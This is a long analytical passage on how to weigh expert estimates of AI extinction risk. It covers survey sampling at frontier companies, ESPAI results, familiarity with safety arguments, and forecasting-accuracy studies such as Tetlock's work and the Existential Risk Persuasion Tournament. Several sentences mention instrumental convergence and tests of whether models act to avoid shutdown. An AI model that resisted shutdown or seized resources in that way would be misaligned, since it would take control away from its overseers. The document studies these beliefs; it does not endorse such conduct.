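A respondent's employer can predict their answer. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey of 44 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. A reader commented that he had correctly predicted much higher estimates from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute than from others. The institute is a non-profit that has long warned about AI and attracts people who agree with it, so the reader could make his prediction without knowing anything about the true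 risk.

Within a frontier company, the average risk estimate depends on how many people the company hires for each kind of work. Suppose safety staff put the risk at 30% and everyone else puts it at 5%. If safety staff make up a tenth of the workforce, the company's mean is 7.5%. If the company doubles their share to a fifth, the mean rises to 10%, even though nobody has learned anything about the risk.

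Departures also change who is left to survey. Jeffrey Ladish told interviewers from Palisade Research that he left Anthropic because AI development needs real government oversight, and Coxon left because he thought neither of his employers was acting responsibly. SMARTmania reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of human extinction at at least 10%, said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. A survey of current staff would include Nanda but miss Ladish and Coxon. The worried people who remain may be those most confident that their own work helps, and that confidence could lower their risk estimates.

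### Academia and industry in ESPAI

In the 2023 round, academics and industry researchers gave the same median, 5%, for an extinction-level outcome. Their answers on the long-run question were also similar. Grace and colleagues report these medians for the five outcomes:

| Long-run outcome | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 12.75% |
| On balance good | 25% | 30% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
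| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

Industry researchers were somewhat more hopeful about good outcomes but no less worried about extremely bad ones. This counts against the simple idea that working for a company makes people deny the danger. The UCL team's survey is further evidence against it, since similar shares of academics and industry researchers named existential risk as their main worry.

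Because both groups have a median of 5%, weighting one more heavily than the other would not change the 2023 median. In each group, at least half the respondents answered 5% or less and at least half answered 5% or more, so the same is true of any weighted mixture of the two. The median would still be 5% if an analyst counted every industry researcher ten times or left them all out.

Weighting by employer could change the mean, because two groups with the same median can give quite different answers. About 47% of all respondents gave at least 10%. If industry researchers made up a sixth of the respondents and academics the rest, the share of industry researchers giving at least 10% could be anywhere from 32% to 50% without changing either group's median. Above 50%, the industry median would be at least 10%, and below 32%, more than half of the academics would have to have given at least 10%,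 which would raise their median instead. An analyst could try to calculate the two means from the published answers.

Neither figure would reveal much about opinion at frontier companies. For example, a tenth of the industry respondents might have worked at one and all put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50%, while 44% of the others put it at 10% or more. The share of industry respondents giving at least 10% would then be 0.9 × 44% + 10% = 49.6%. The industry median would still be 5%, even though the best-informed tenth had answered 50%.

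For the December 2024 round, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives a median of 10% for all respondents and no separate figures for academia and industry. Separate figures would be more informative this time because 51% of the pooled answers were 10% or higher. If that share differed by only a few points between the groups, one could have a median of 10% and the other 5%, and weighting by employer could then halve the estimate. But the split would have the same weakness as in 2023, and the frontier staff who no longer publish would still be missing.

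There seems to be no published survey that drew its respondents from a full list of frontier-company staff and asked them about extinction.

### Employees who speak in public

Without such a survey, people have relied on the public opinions of individual employees. Hubinger's figure is more than 10%, Nanda's at least 10%, Irving's about 50% and Williams's 70%. If the two minimum figures are counted as exactly 10%, the average is 35%.

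That average has no clear meaning because the four figures cover different periods and Williams's is also conditional. An analyst would have to guess how each person would have answered the same question before combining the figures.

Even if all four had answered the same question, nobody would know how their choice to speak relates to their opinions. Two hypothetical companies, each with 1,000 researchers, show why this matters. At both, worried researchers put the risk at 40% and unworried ones put it at 2%.

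| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Worried researchers | 50 | 500 |
| Worried researchers who speak publicly | 10 | 10 |
| Unworried researchers | 950 | 500 |
| Unworried researchers who speak publicly | 5 | 5 |
| Mean of public statements | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| Mean of all researchers | 3.9% | 21% |

A journalist would hear the same fifteen opinions from each company. At company A, worried researchers speak up readily and are greatly over-represented, while at company B most of them keep quiet, perhaps for fear of losing their jobs. Nobody could tell the two companies apart from the statements alone, and more volunteers would not help unless the journalist also knew how likely each kind of researcher was to speak.

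Palisade's interviews have this problem in a milder form, because its staff sought out participants. They recorded 22 conversations and had published 12 by the time of SMARTmania's report. Palisade acknowledges that mainly people with something to say agreed to take part. The only interviewee from Anthropic, Ladish, no longer worked there, so the series includes none of the company's current staff.

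Some people who have worked at AI companies reject the warnings. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could prove them wrong. She did not offer a probability of her own. An average of published figures is probably too high because it leaves out anyone who thinks no figure is justified.

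Signatures on open letters, such as "Pacing the Frontier" of July 2026, don't show employees' average estimate of the risk either. A signature shows that a person endorses the text, but not how probable they think a catastrophe is. An employee who didn't sign may disagree, fear the employer's reaction or never have seen the letter.

A single sincere public statement from a well-informed insider can still refute the claim that no such insider takes extinction seriously. But public statements can't support Coxon's much broader claim, quoted by the L.A. Times, that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That claim is about a whole group, and the survey of NLP researchers showed that researchers can be badly wrong about what their colleagues think.

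### How to survey company staff

A usable survey would start from a complete list of the staff it is meant to represent. Professional networking sites can't provide one, because some staff don't list their employer there. The company would therefore have to supply each person's name and team from its own records. The list should also include people who left in the previous year or two, since some leave because of their opinions about the risk.

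With a full list, the survey team could keep inviting people until most had answered, and the company could help by letting them take part during paid working time. At a response rate of 80%, the bias would be a fifth of any gap between respondents and non-respondents. The team should report the response rate for each kind of work, so that readers can see whether capability staff were less likely to respond.

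Employees would also need to trust that their employer could not identify them. An outside organisation should hold the answers and publish no figures for very small groups, since the median of a three-person policy team could reveal what its members think. The company should state in writing that taking part does not breach any confidentiality agreement.

A method called randomised response can protect people who don't trust such promises. Each employee privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever they believe, and those who get tails say truthfully whether they put the risk at 10% or more. No one can infer a person's opinion from a "yes", because the coin may have produced it. If the true share is s, the expected share of "yes" answers is ½ + s/2. A survey in which 70% say "yes" therefore implies that s is 40%.

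This protection adds noise to the estimate. With 400 respondents, the standard error of that 40% would be 4.6 points, compared with 2.4 if everyone had answered directly. The method also estimates only the share of respondents above a threshold, so the team would need further questions to estimate a mean.

The company must have no control over publication, because it could otherwise release reassuring results and suppress alarming ones, or the reverse if alarm suited it. Before anyone answers, it should sign an agreement that lets the survey team publish the results whatever they are. The team should also publish its questions and planned analysis in advance, as Grace and colleagues did for ESPAI in 2023. Insider.gr reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for independent outsiders to take part in evaluating models. A company willing to allow that could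 also let outsiders survey its staff.

The survey should repeat ESPAI's general question word for word, so that analysts can compare staff with other researchers. Separate questions about capability, loss of control and society's response would show where the two groups disagree. Inside knowledge would be a plausible explanation if frontier staff differed from academics only on capability, but a less plausible one if they differed only on society's response.

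The team could test whether the job itself changes people's estimates by questioning new employees before they start and again a year later. It could also question, at the same two times, people who turned down an offer from the company, since they would have followed the same public news without seeing internal results. If those who joined moved from 10% to 15% while those who declined moved from 10% to 13%, the job would account for about two points of the increase. Comparing employees who hold similar amounts of company stock but have different access to unreleased models would then help show whether those two points came from knowledge or from incentives.

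## Knowledge of the risk arguments

A researcher can have thousands of citations, thirty years in the field and a job at a frontier AI company without ever having read a careful argument that AI could cause human extinction. Other people have studied that question for years but published little or nothing at the leading AI conferences. If an expert is someone who has studied the subject under discussion, an analyst should give extra weight to people who have studied catastrophic risk, and cannot identify them by citations, seniority or employer.

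The case for this criterion is that people rarely learn the arguments through ordinary technical work. One of the best known is instrumental convergence, the argument that a capable system with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources and stop people from switching it off, because both would help it reach that goal. A researcher who trains image classifiers may never come across this argument or the best objections to it, and may dismiss the danger because they are picturing a robot revolt in a film.

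Weighting respondents by their knowledge of the risk arguments may overrepresent those who already feared extinction, because they have the strongest motive to read about it.

### Amount of thought in ESPAI

In the 2023 round of the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% for an extinction-level outcome. The median was 5% among those who had thought little or very little about them.

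The difference is smaller than these medians suggest. The median of 9% among people who had thought a lot means that at most half of them answered 10% or more. They made up roughly 41% of the sample. Across the three versions of the extinction question, about 46.5% of all respondents answered 10% or more. If the 9% covers all three versions and exactly half of the people who had thought a lot answered 10% or more, about 44% of everyone else did. The gap at the 10% mark is then about six percentage points, though it may be wider between only the people at the two extremes.

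How much thought respondents report is also a loose measure of their knowledge. A respondent who has often wondered how smarter-than-human machines would affect employment could truthfully answer "a lot" without having read anything about extinction.

People who had thought more about AI risks gave higher estimates, though one might have expected lower ones, since they have presumably had more practice with small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI varied by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Their estimates were much lower when the question came with examples of the odds of rare events.

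### Conflicting figures on the long-run question

For the long-run question, Grace and colleagues published two sets of results by amount of thought. They contradict each other.

| | Little or very little thought | A lot or a great deal |
|---|---|---|
| Gave "extremely good" more than 10% | 68% | 41% |
| Median for "extremely good" | 10% | 15% |
| Gave "extremely bad" more than 10% | 34% | 71% |
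| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% |

If the median for "extremely bad" among people who had thought a lot is 5%, at least half of them answered 5% or less, so 71% cannot have answered more than 10%. The percentages for "extremely good" are also impossible. If the median is 15%, at least half the group answered more than 10%, so the share cannot be 41%. If the median is 10%, at most half answered more than 10%, so the share cannot be 68%. Only the 34% is consistent with the medians.

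The 71% is almost certainly the mistake, because it doesn't fit the results for the whole sample. If 71% of the 1,113 respondents who had thought a lot about the subject and 34% of the 621 who had thought little about it gave "extremely bad" a probability of more than 10%, that is about 1,000 people. But only 38% of all 2,704 respondents, about 1,030 people, gave it 10% or more. Only about 3% of the remaining 970 or so respondents could then have answered that high, which is not credible for people who had presumably given the subject a moderate amount of thought.

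The two percentages for "extremely good" would be consistent with the medians if they were swapped, so someone may have mixed up the columns. A swap would not explain the 71%, because both groups have a median of 5% for "extremely bad". The paper's preprint has the same four percentages, so the problem predates the journal version. Anyone who wants to settle the question can use the open-source code that AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced in December 2024. Nobody should rely on the 71% until someone publishes a corrected table.

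Without it, there is only weak evidence that thoughtful respondents are more worried. Their median was higher on the extinction question but the same for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, and they were slightly more hopeful about an "extremely good" one.

### Familiarity with safety concepts

A smaller survey, Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), measured knowledge more directly. (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) The 111 respondents work on AI or study it at graduate level. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, along with about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and participants in a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety.

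Respondents rated their familiarity with four machine learning concepts, such as logistic regression, and four AI safety concepts on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The table shows the share who had never heard of each safety concept or had only heard of it.

| Concept | Meaning | Never or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
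| Scalable oversight | Keeping control of systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different goals lead to the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |

(The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence. In the body of the paper, that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

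The respondents who knew least about AI safety concepts were also the least concerned. Those more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" (correlation −0.23). Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it.

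The data support this only weakly. A correlation of −0.23 means familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The significance levels in the paper imply that about 80 people answered the questions about beliefs. In a sample that size, chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about one time in 25. The 15% probably represents three or four people.

The link between familiarity and agreement also depends on the statement. Familiarity with the safety concepts was almost unrelated to agreement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.09. More than three-quarters of respondents agreed with that statement, including many who had never heard of instrumental convergence. Field measured agreement and did not ask for probabilities, so the survey can't be used to calculate how much higher well-informed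 respondents' risk estimates would be.

About ten safety researchers may explain most of the correlation. They made up 9% of the sample, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on the five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If they also rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence two points or more above everyone else's, their answers could produce a correlation of about −0.2 even if familiarity made no difference among the other hundred respondents.

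Another problem is that all four safety concepts come from writing by people who take the danger seriously. A critic might know the reasons for doubting that language models will ever have their own goals and still score badly on coherent extrapolated volition. Conversely, the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning concepts.

Many AI researchers instead attribute concern about AI risk largely to ignorance of AI research. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research, 44% answered "to a large extent" and 11% "almost entirely". Each side can therefore point to something the other hasn't studied, and an analyst who measures only knowledge of safety concepts accepts one side's view of which knowledge matters.

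### People who work on catastrophic risk

Full-time specialists give far higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of invited leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median answer to ESPAI's general question in 2023.

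The two surveys are not directly comparable. The summit's question covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, including nuclear war, and the surveys were more than two years apart, during which AI progressed rapidly. The largest difference is who answered. The summit's organisers acknowledged that their sample probably leans towards people who already believed that these risks deserve dedicated work. Someone who studied the arguments and decided that the danger was negligible would have little reason to attend and might not be invited.

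Other specialists who have studied the risk can give quite different figures. The 15 existential-risk experts in Karger and colleagues' 2022 study, for example, gave a median estimate of 4.75% for extinction caused by AI.

The attendees also disagreed widely among themselves, despite years of study. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the highest was 95%. Part of this spread comes from different readings of the word "disempowerment". One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

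*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study that MIT published in June 2026, defines catastrophe far more broadly than an extinction-level outcome, so its ratings should not be compared with the summit's 25% or ESPAI's 9%. On a different question, specialists in overreliance on AI ranked that risk lower than the full group did, which suggests that specialists don't always see their own subject as the most alarming.

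### Does study cause worry, or worry cause study?

Two explanations fit the finding that people who know the arguments are more worried. They may have learned something that justifies a higher estimate, or they may have started with a higher estimate and studied the subject because of it. Grace and colleagues mention both and do not claim to know which is right.

A single survey cannot show whether studying the risk arguments raises researchers' estimates or whether worried researchers are more likely to study them. Suppose that 500 researchers put the risk at 20% and another 500 put it at 2%. If 40% of the first group and 10% of the second study the arguments, and nobody changes their mind, the 250 who study them will average 16.4% and the other 750 will average 9.2%. Now suppose instead that all 1,000 researchers start with an average of 9.2%, and that 250 chosen at random study the arguments,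 which raise their average to 16.4%. The survey would find the same averages in both cases.

Selection continues after people start reading. A researcher who reads two papers on extinction risk and finds them convincing may read fifty more, while one who finds them unconvincing and returns to computer vision will later say that they have given the subject little thought. Even if the arguments initially persuaded and put off equal numbers of readers, the most knowledgeable group would consist mainly of people who agreed.

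Asking the same AI researchers every year for their risk estimate and what they had read about the risk would show whether higher estimates came before or after the reading. If those who took up the subject already had higher estimates the year before, that would suggest selection. If their estimates had been ordinary and rose only after they started reading, the arguments would be the more likely cause. Such a survey would need a large panel. Zhang and colleagues followed 68 researchers from 2016 to 2019, and if one in ten of them had taken up the subject in that time, the comparison would have included only about seven such people.

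The Harvard survey questioned the same people before and after an evening event. They heard a roughly 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by a moderated conversation and questions. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median response among the 89 people who answered both times rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

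| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The largest shift was among people who had heard least about the arguments, which seems to support the view that arguments change minds. But there was no control group, and Soares co-wrote the paper. Some people may have raised their answers because they sensed what the speaker hoped for. Another 40 people answered only before the event, so it is unknown whether they left unpersuaded. The shift among self-described experts amounts to just two people.

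Before the talk, risk estimates had no significant relationship with prior familiarity with the arguments. Newcomers, who had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, arrived about as worried as people who knew the arguments well. For this audience at least, much of the worry came before they studied the arguments. However, this was a public audience, and AI researchers may come to the subject differently.

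Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings, which avoids the problem that people who choose to read risk arguments may differ from those who don't. Two were warnings about AI, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The third was Bill Joy's essay on dangerous technologies in general, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to show that the readings had an effect.

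That is not strong evidence that arguments don't matter. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If individual ratings typically changed by 0.7 points on the five-point scale, the experiment would have missed a true difference of 0.4 points between two readings about half the time. Reading for five minutes is also very different from studying a subject for years. A better experiment would pay several hundred AI researchers to study for ten hours, with half assigned at random to the risk arguments and half to an unrelated topic, and ask everyone for their estimate again six months later. The reading list on risk should include the best objections, because otherwise the experiment would measure the effect of hearing only one side.

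A third kind of evidence would be records of what people believed before they entered risk research. A university could ask all new doctoral students in machine learning for their estimate of catastrophic risk and check five years later who had moved into risk research. Asking current specialists to recall their earlier views would be cheaper but less reliable, because people who have changed their minds often misremember what they used to think.

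None of this evidence would show that the higher estimate is correct. If a random group of researchers read about the risk and raised their estimate from 5% to 15%, the analyst would know that the arguments are persuasive. Bad arguments can also persuade people, particularly when nobody can check the conclusion.

### Theologians and nuclear engineers

Other fields have the same difficulty. In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 15% accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with more than 70% of specialists in the philosophy of religion. These specialists know the arguments about God's existence better than their colleagues do, but few atheists would treat the result as strong evidence that God exists. They would reply that believers are more likely to devote a career to the question. The same objection applies even more clearly to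 theologians, who often train within a church.

Nuclear engineers select themselves in the opposite direction, because someone who thinks reactors are unacceptably dangerous is unlikely to spend a career designing them. Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith reported in 1993 that physicists, chemists and engineers saw less risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than life scientists did. The physical scientists may have understood the technology better, or people who were comfortable with it may have been more likely to choose those professions.

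Self-selection doesn't make specialists wrong, but fields differ in how much evidence is available to correct them. Engineers can compare their predictions with records of component failures, radiation doses and accidents, and outsiders can check those records without trusting the engineers. Philosophers of religion have no comparable records. Specialists in AI catastrophe are somewhere in between. Some of their arguments have consequences that researchers can test on existing systems, such as whether models act to avoid being shut down. But a successful prediction supports only one step of the argument, and no record exists for the final step to extinction.

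Optimism about AI may have drawn researchers to the field, just as people who are comfortable with reactors are more likely to become nuclear engineers. An analyst who discounts risk specialists because worried people choose that work should be equally suspicious of people who chose to build the technology. Giving either group extra weight would also give extra weight to the optimism or worry that led its members to join.

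### Testing knowledge instead of agreement

An analyst could reduce the problem by testing what respondents know instead of asking how much they have thought about the risk or where they work. A survey could ask for the strongest argument that AI will cause an extinction-level outcome and the strongest objection to it. Judges from both camps, without seeing respondents' own estimates, would decide whether supporters of each position would accept the respondent's statement of it. A sceptic who could explain instrumental convergence accurately would pass, and a worried respondent who could not state a serious objection would fail.

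Such a test would still miss people who read a little, lost interest and never learned the arguments well. It would also take much longer than ticking "a great deal", so fewer people would complete it. But respondents could pass it without agreeing with either side, so it could show whether informed sceptics are rare because the arguments are convincing or only appear rare because they do not attend summits on existential risk.

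If respondents who passed a test of the arguments gave much the same range of answers as those who failed, weighting by knowledge would have little effect on the estimate. If those who passed gave higher answers, that would be a better reason to give them extra weight than ESPAI's 9% and 5%, but the analyst would still need evidence that people who understand the arguments forecast more accurately.

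## Whether credentials predict accurate forecasts

Respondents with more knowledge, higher rank or access to unreleased models should get extra weight only if they tend to be right more often. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction, but since the 1980s researchers have collected and scored many thousands of forecasts about politics, science and technology, including some about AI. Some researchers have checked whether forecasters with better credentials got better scores.

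### Scoring a probability

The most common measure is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of f, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

Brier score = (f − x)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, an interview by Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock recalled that the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election, while the most overconfident went as high as 98%. She lost, so a 70% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49 and a 98% forecast gets 0.96, where lower is better. Had she won, the scores would have been 0.09 and 0.0004. If her real chance was 70%, the 70% forecast would score 0.21 on average and the 98% forecast 0.29. Forecasters therefore score best, on average,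 by stating what they believe.

But the overconfident forecaster would have looked better if Clinton had won, so one event is weak evidence of skill. Researchers therefore average the score over many questions, and often split the average into calibration and refinement. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Refinement is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. A weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning has excellent calibration, but the forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

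### Political experts

Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasting. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), he collected 82,361 probability estimates over about twenty years from 284 experts, who averaged more than 12 years in their specialties. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes how experts divided ten points among the three possible outcomes of a typical question, such as a government keeping, losing or strengthening its position at the next election. Tetlock asked about events inside and outside each expert's field.

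In Tetlock's 2005 book, specialists hardly did better than experts from other fields who answered the same questions. Doctorates, long experience and access to classified information also made little difference. *Journal of Accountancy*, like many other outlets, reported that the experts did no better than monkeys throwing darts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) rejects that reading. The experts struggled to beat a simple rule that assumes events will keep happening as often as they have in the past, but that rule is much harder to beat than random guessing.

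Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes the critic Louis Menand, who summarised Tetlock's book as finding that experts' accuracy fell as their self-confidence and fame rose and, beyond a certain point, as their knowledge deepened. Fame itself may not have worsened their judgement. Tetlock's explanation is that experts who want media attention should avoid sounding unsure, and that confident people make larger errors when they are wrong. This is a reason not to give Geoffrey Hinton or Yann LeCun extra weight for being quoted often by journalists. It is weaker evidence about citations, which come from other researchers rather than the media.

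In a small part of the project that looked further ahead, specialists did better on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which national borders would change. Some of these forecasts could not be scored until 2022. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' average Brier score was 0.034, against 0.057 for everyone else. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that chance easily explains.

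The specialists' lead on nuclear weapons also grew as forecasts looked further ahead. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a companion article, measures how often forecasters gave a country that acquired nuclear weapons a higher probability than one that did not. In 25-year forecasts, specialists did so about 97% of the time and generalists 89%.

This result is the most encouraging one for weighting by subject knowledge. The credential was also closely tied to the question, because in 1997 Tetlock counted people as specialists only if they had written articles or other analyses on the topic. However, there were only 15 nuclear specialists across the two years, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed their nuclear status. Tetlock and colleagues also recoded the outcomes as if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired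 a bomb, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the danger in their own subject because doing so makes their work seem important. Specialists and non-specialists both overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but specialists did so less. Analysts therefore have reason not to assume that people who study AI catastrophe inflate the risk, though one small study of a different danger can't rule this out.

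The specialists' lead in Brier score came almost entirely from refinement (0.032 against 0.054), meaning they were better at telling risky countries from safe ones. Their calibration was almost the same as the others' (0.002 against 0.003). Respondents to a survey about extinction estimate one probability instead of sorting a list of cases, and the specialists had almost no advantage in judging how high a probability should be.

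### Standing among colleagues

Scientists might do better on factual questions in their own subject. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested this in six workshops with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity, ranging from relative novices to people with up to 50 years of experience. After introductions, each participant privately rated everyone in the room from 0 to 10 on how well they would do. Each workshop used five to ten questions with known answers that participants were unlikely to have seen, such as the results of unpublished experiments.

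Participants gave higher expertise ratings to people who had worked longer, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84 across the workshops. Ratings were less closely related to publications. Participants largely agreed about who the experts were, even when they had just met, and their ratings of themselves matched the ratings others gave them.

These ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. The correlation between the two was not statistically significant in any workshop, either for participants' first answers or for those they gave after discussion. Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify accurate people is to test them.

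Their data do not show that standing is worthless, though. With 13 to 25 people in a workshop, a modest link would usually go undetected. Higher-rated people were more accurate in four of the six workshops before discussion and in five afterwards, though in one of those five only by a hair. Pooling the six correlations, with more weight for larger workshops, gives about 0.19 in favour of the higher-rated people both times. If there were no link, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in sixteen. Even if the link is real, standing accounts for only about 4% of the variation in measured accuracy. (The true share could be somewhat higher, because a handful of questions measures accuracy badly.)

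Burgman and colleagues also describe experience and publication record as unreliable predictors. But they correlated these credentials only with the ratings, and the ratings with accuracy, so their published figures do not directly measure how well either credential predicts accuracy.

The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked academics to predict the results of a behavioural experiment. Full professors did no better than assistant professors or doctoral students, and highly cited academics did no better than those with few citations, according to Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club*. As a group, the academics were better than non-experts at predicting the size of the effects, but not at ranking them. These results favour using credentials to decide whom to survey rather than how much weight to give each answer.

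Experience improves judgement in some fields. Burgman and colleagues mention physics and weather forecasting, where people soon find out whether they were right. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, and can't dispute the result or blame it on a colleague.

AI researchers receive feedback like this in part of their work. Someone who expects a new training method to raise a model's test score can run the experiment and check. Years of experience could well make a researcher better at predicting such results, but they provide no feedback on forecasts about loss of control or what governments would do. A researcher who in 2005 expected human-level machines by 2050 does not yet know whether that was right.

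### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Grace and colleagues cite median estimates of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100: 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among general existential-risk experts. The estimates come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022 with 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants worked first alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally they read another team's arguments and could revise their answers.

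Experts were more worried than superforecasters about other dangers as well as AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median estimate for extinction from any cause was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear war, so part of the disagreement may come from how dangerous people think the world is in general, rather than from anything specific to AI.

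The organisers classed applicants as experts from their publications and work history. But about 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. The dropout rate was also higher among experts, at 51% compared with 19% for superforecasters. So the tournament compared superforecasters with experts who had volunteered to discuss existential risks for months and had not dropped out, rather than with typical AI researchers.

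Neither side changed its views much after four months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views once the prospect of being proved wrong became remote. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This pattern fits their explanation, but it could also arise if worried people think AI will become dangerous later on.

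The tournament also scored participants on how well they predicted one another's forecasts, and those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. Their success may not reflect special insight, because people tend to assume that others think as they do, and most participants gave low estimates. Someone with a low estimate would predict the rest fairly well just by making that assumption, while someone who put the risk of extinction at 30% would not.

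### How the tournament forecasts turned out

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had almost identical accuracy. The best and worst groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

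Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between the groups. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a gain more than five times the largest difference in accuracy between groups.

Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI itself, but the experts underestimated it less. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

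| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

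When each of the four outcomes is scored as having happened or not, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both groups would have done better by forecasting 50% every time. The four outcomes are not really separate tests, because the same rapid improvement in language models drove all of them.

In both AI and climate technology, experts expected faster change than superforecasters did, which brought them closer to the truth on AI and further from it on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Perhaps people who choose to work on a technology tend to believe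 in it, and the AI experts did better because theirs happened to advance quickly, rather than because they knew their subject better.

Cautious forecasts also did better in the overall scores. A formula that assumed nothing would change beat the typical individual, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur. Someone could score well on such questions by doubting every dramatic forecast, but the same habit would have produced terrible forecasts of AI progress. The scores cannot establish whether a catastrophe from AI is more like the events that did not occur or more like the Olympiad gold medal, so they cannot show whether the doubter or the believer is the better guide to that risk.

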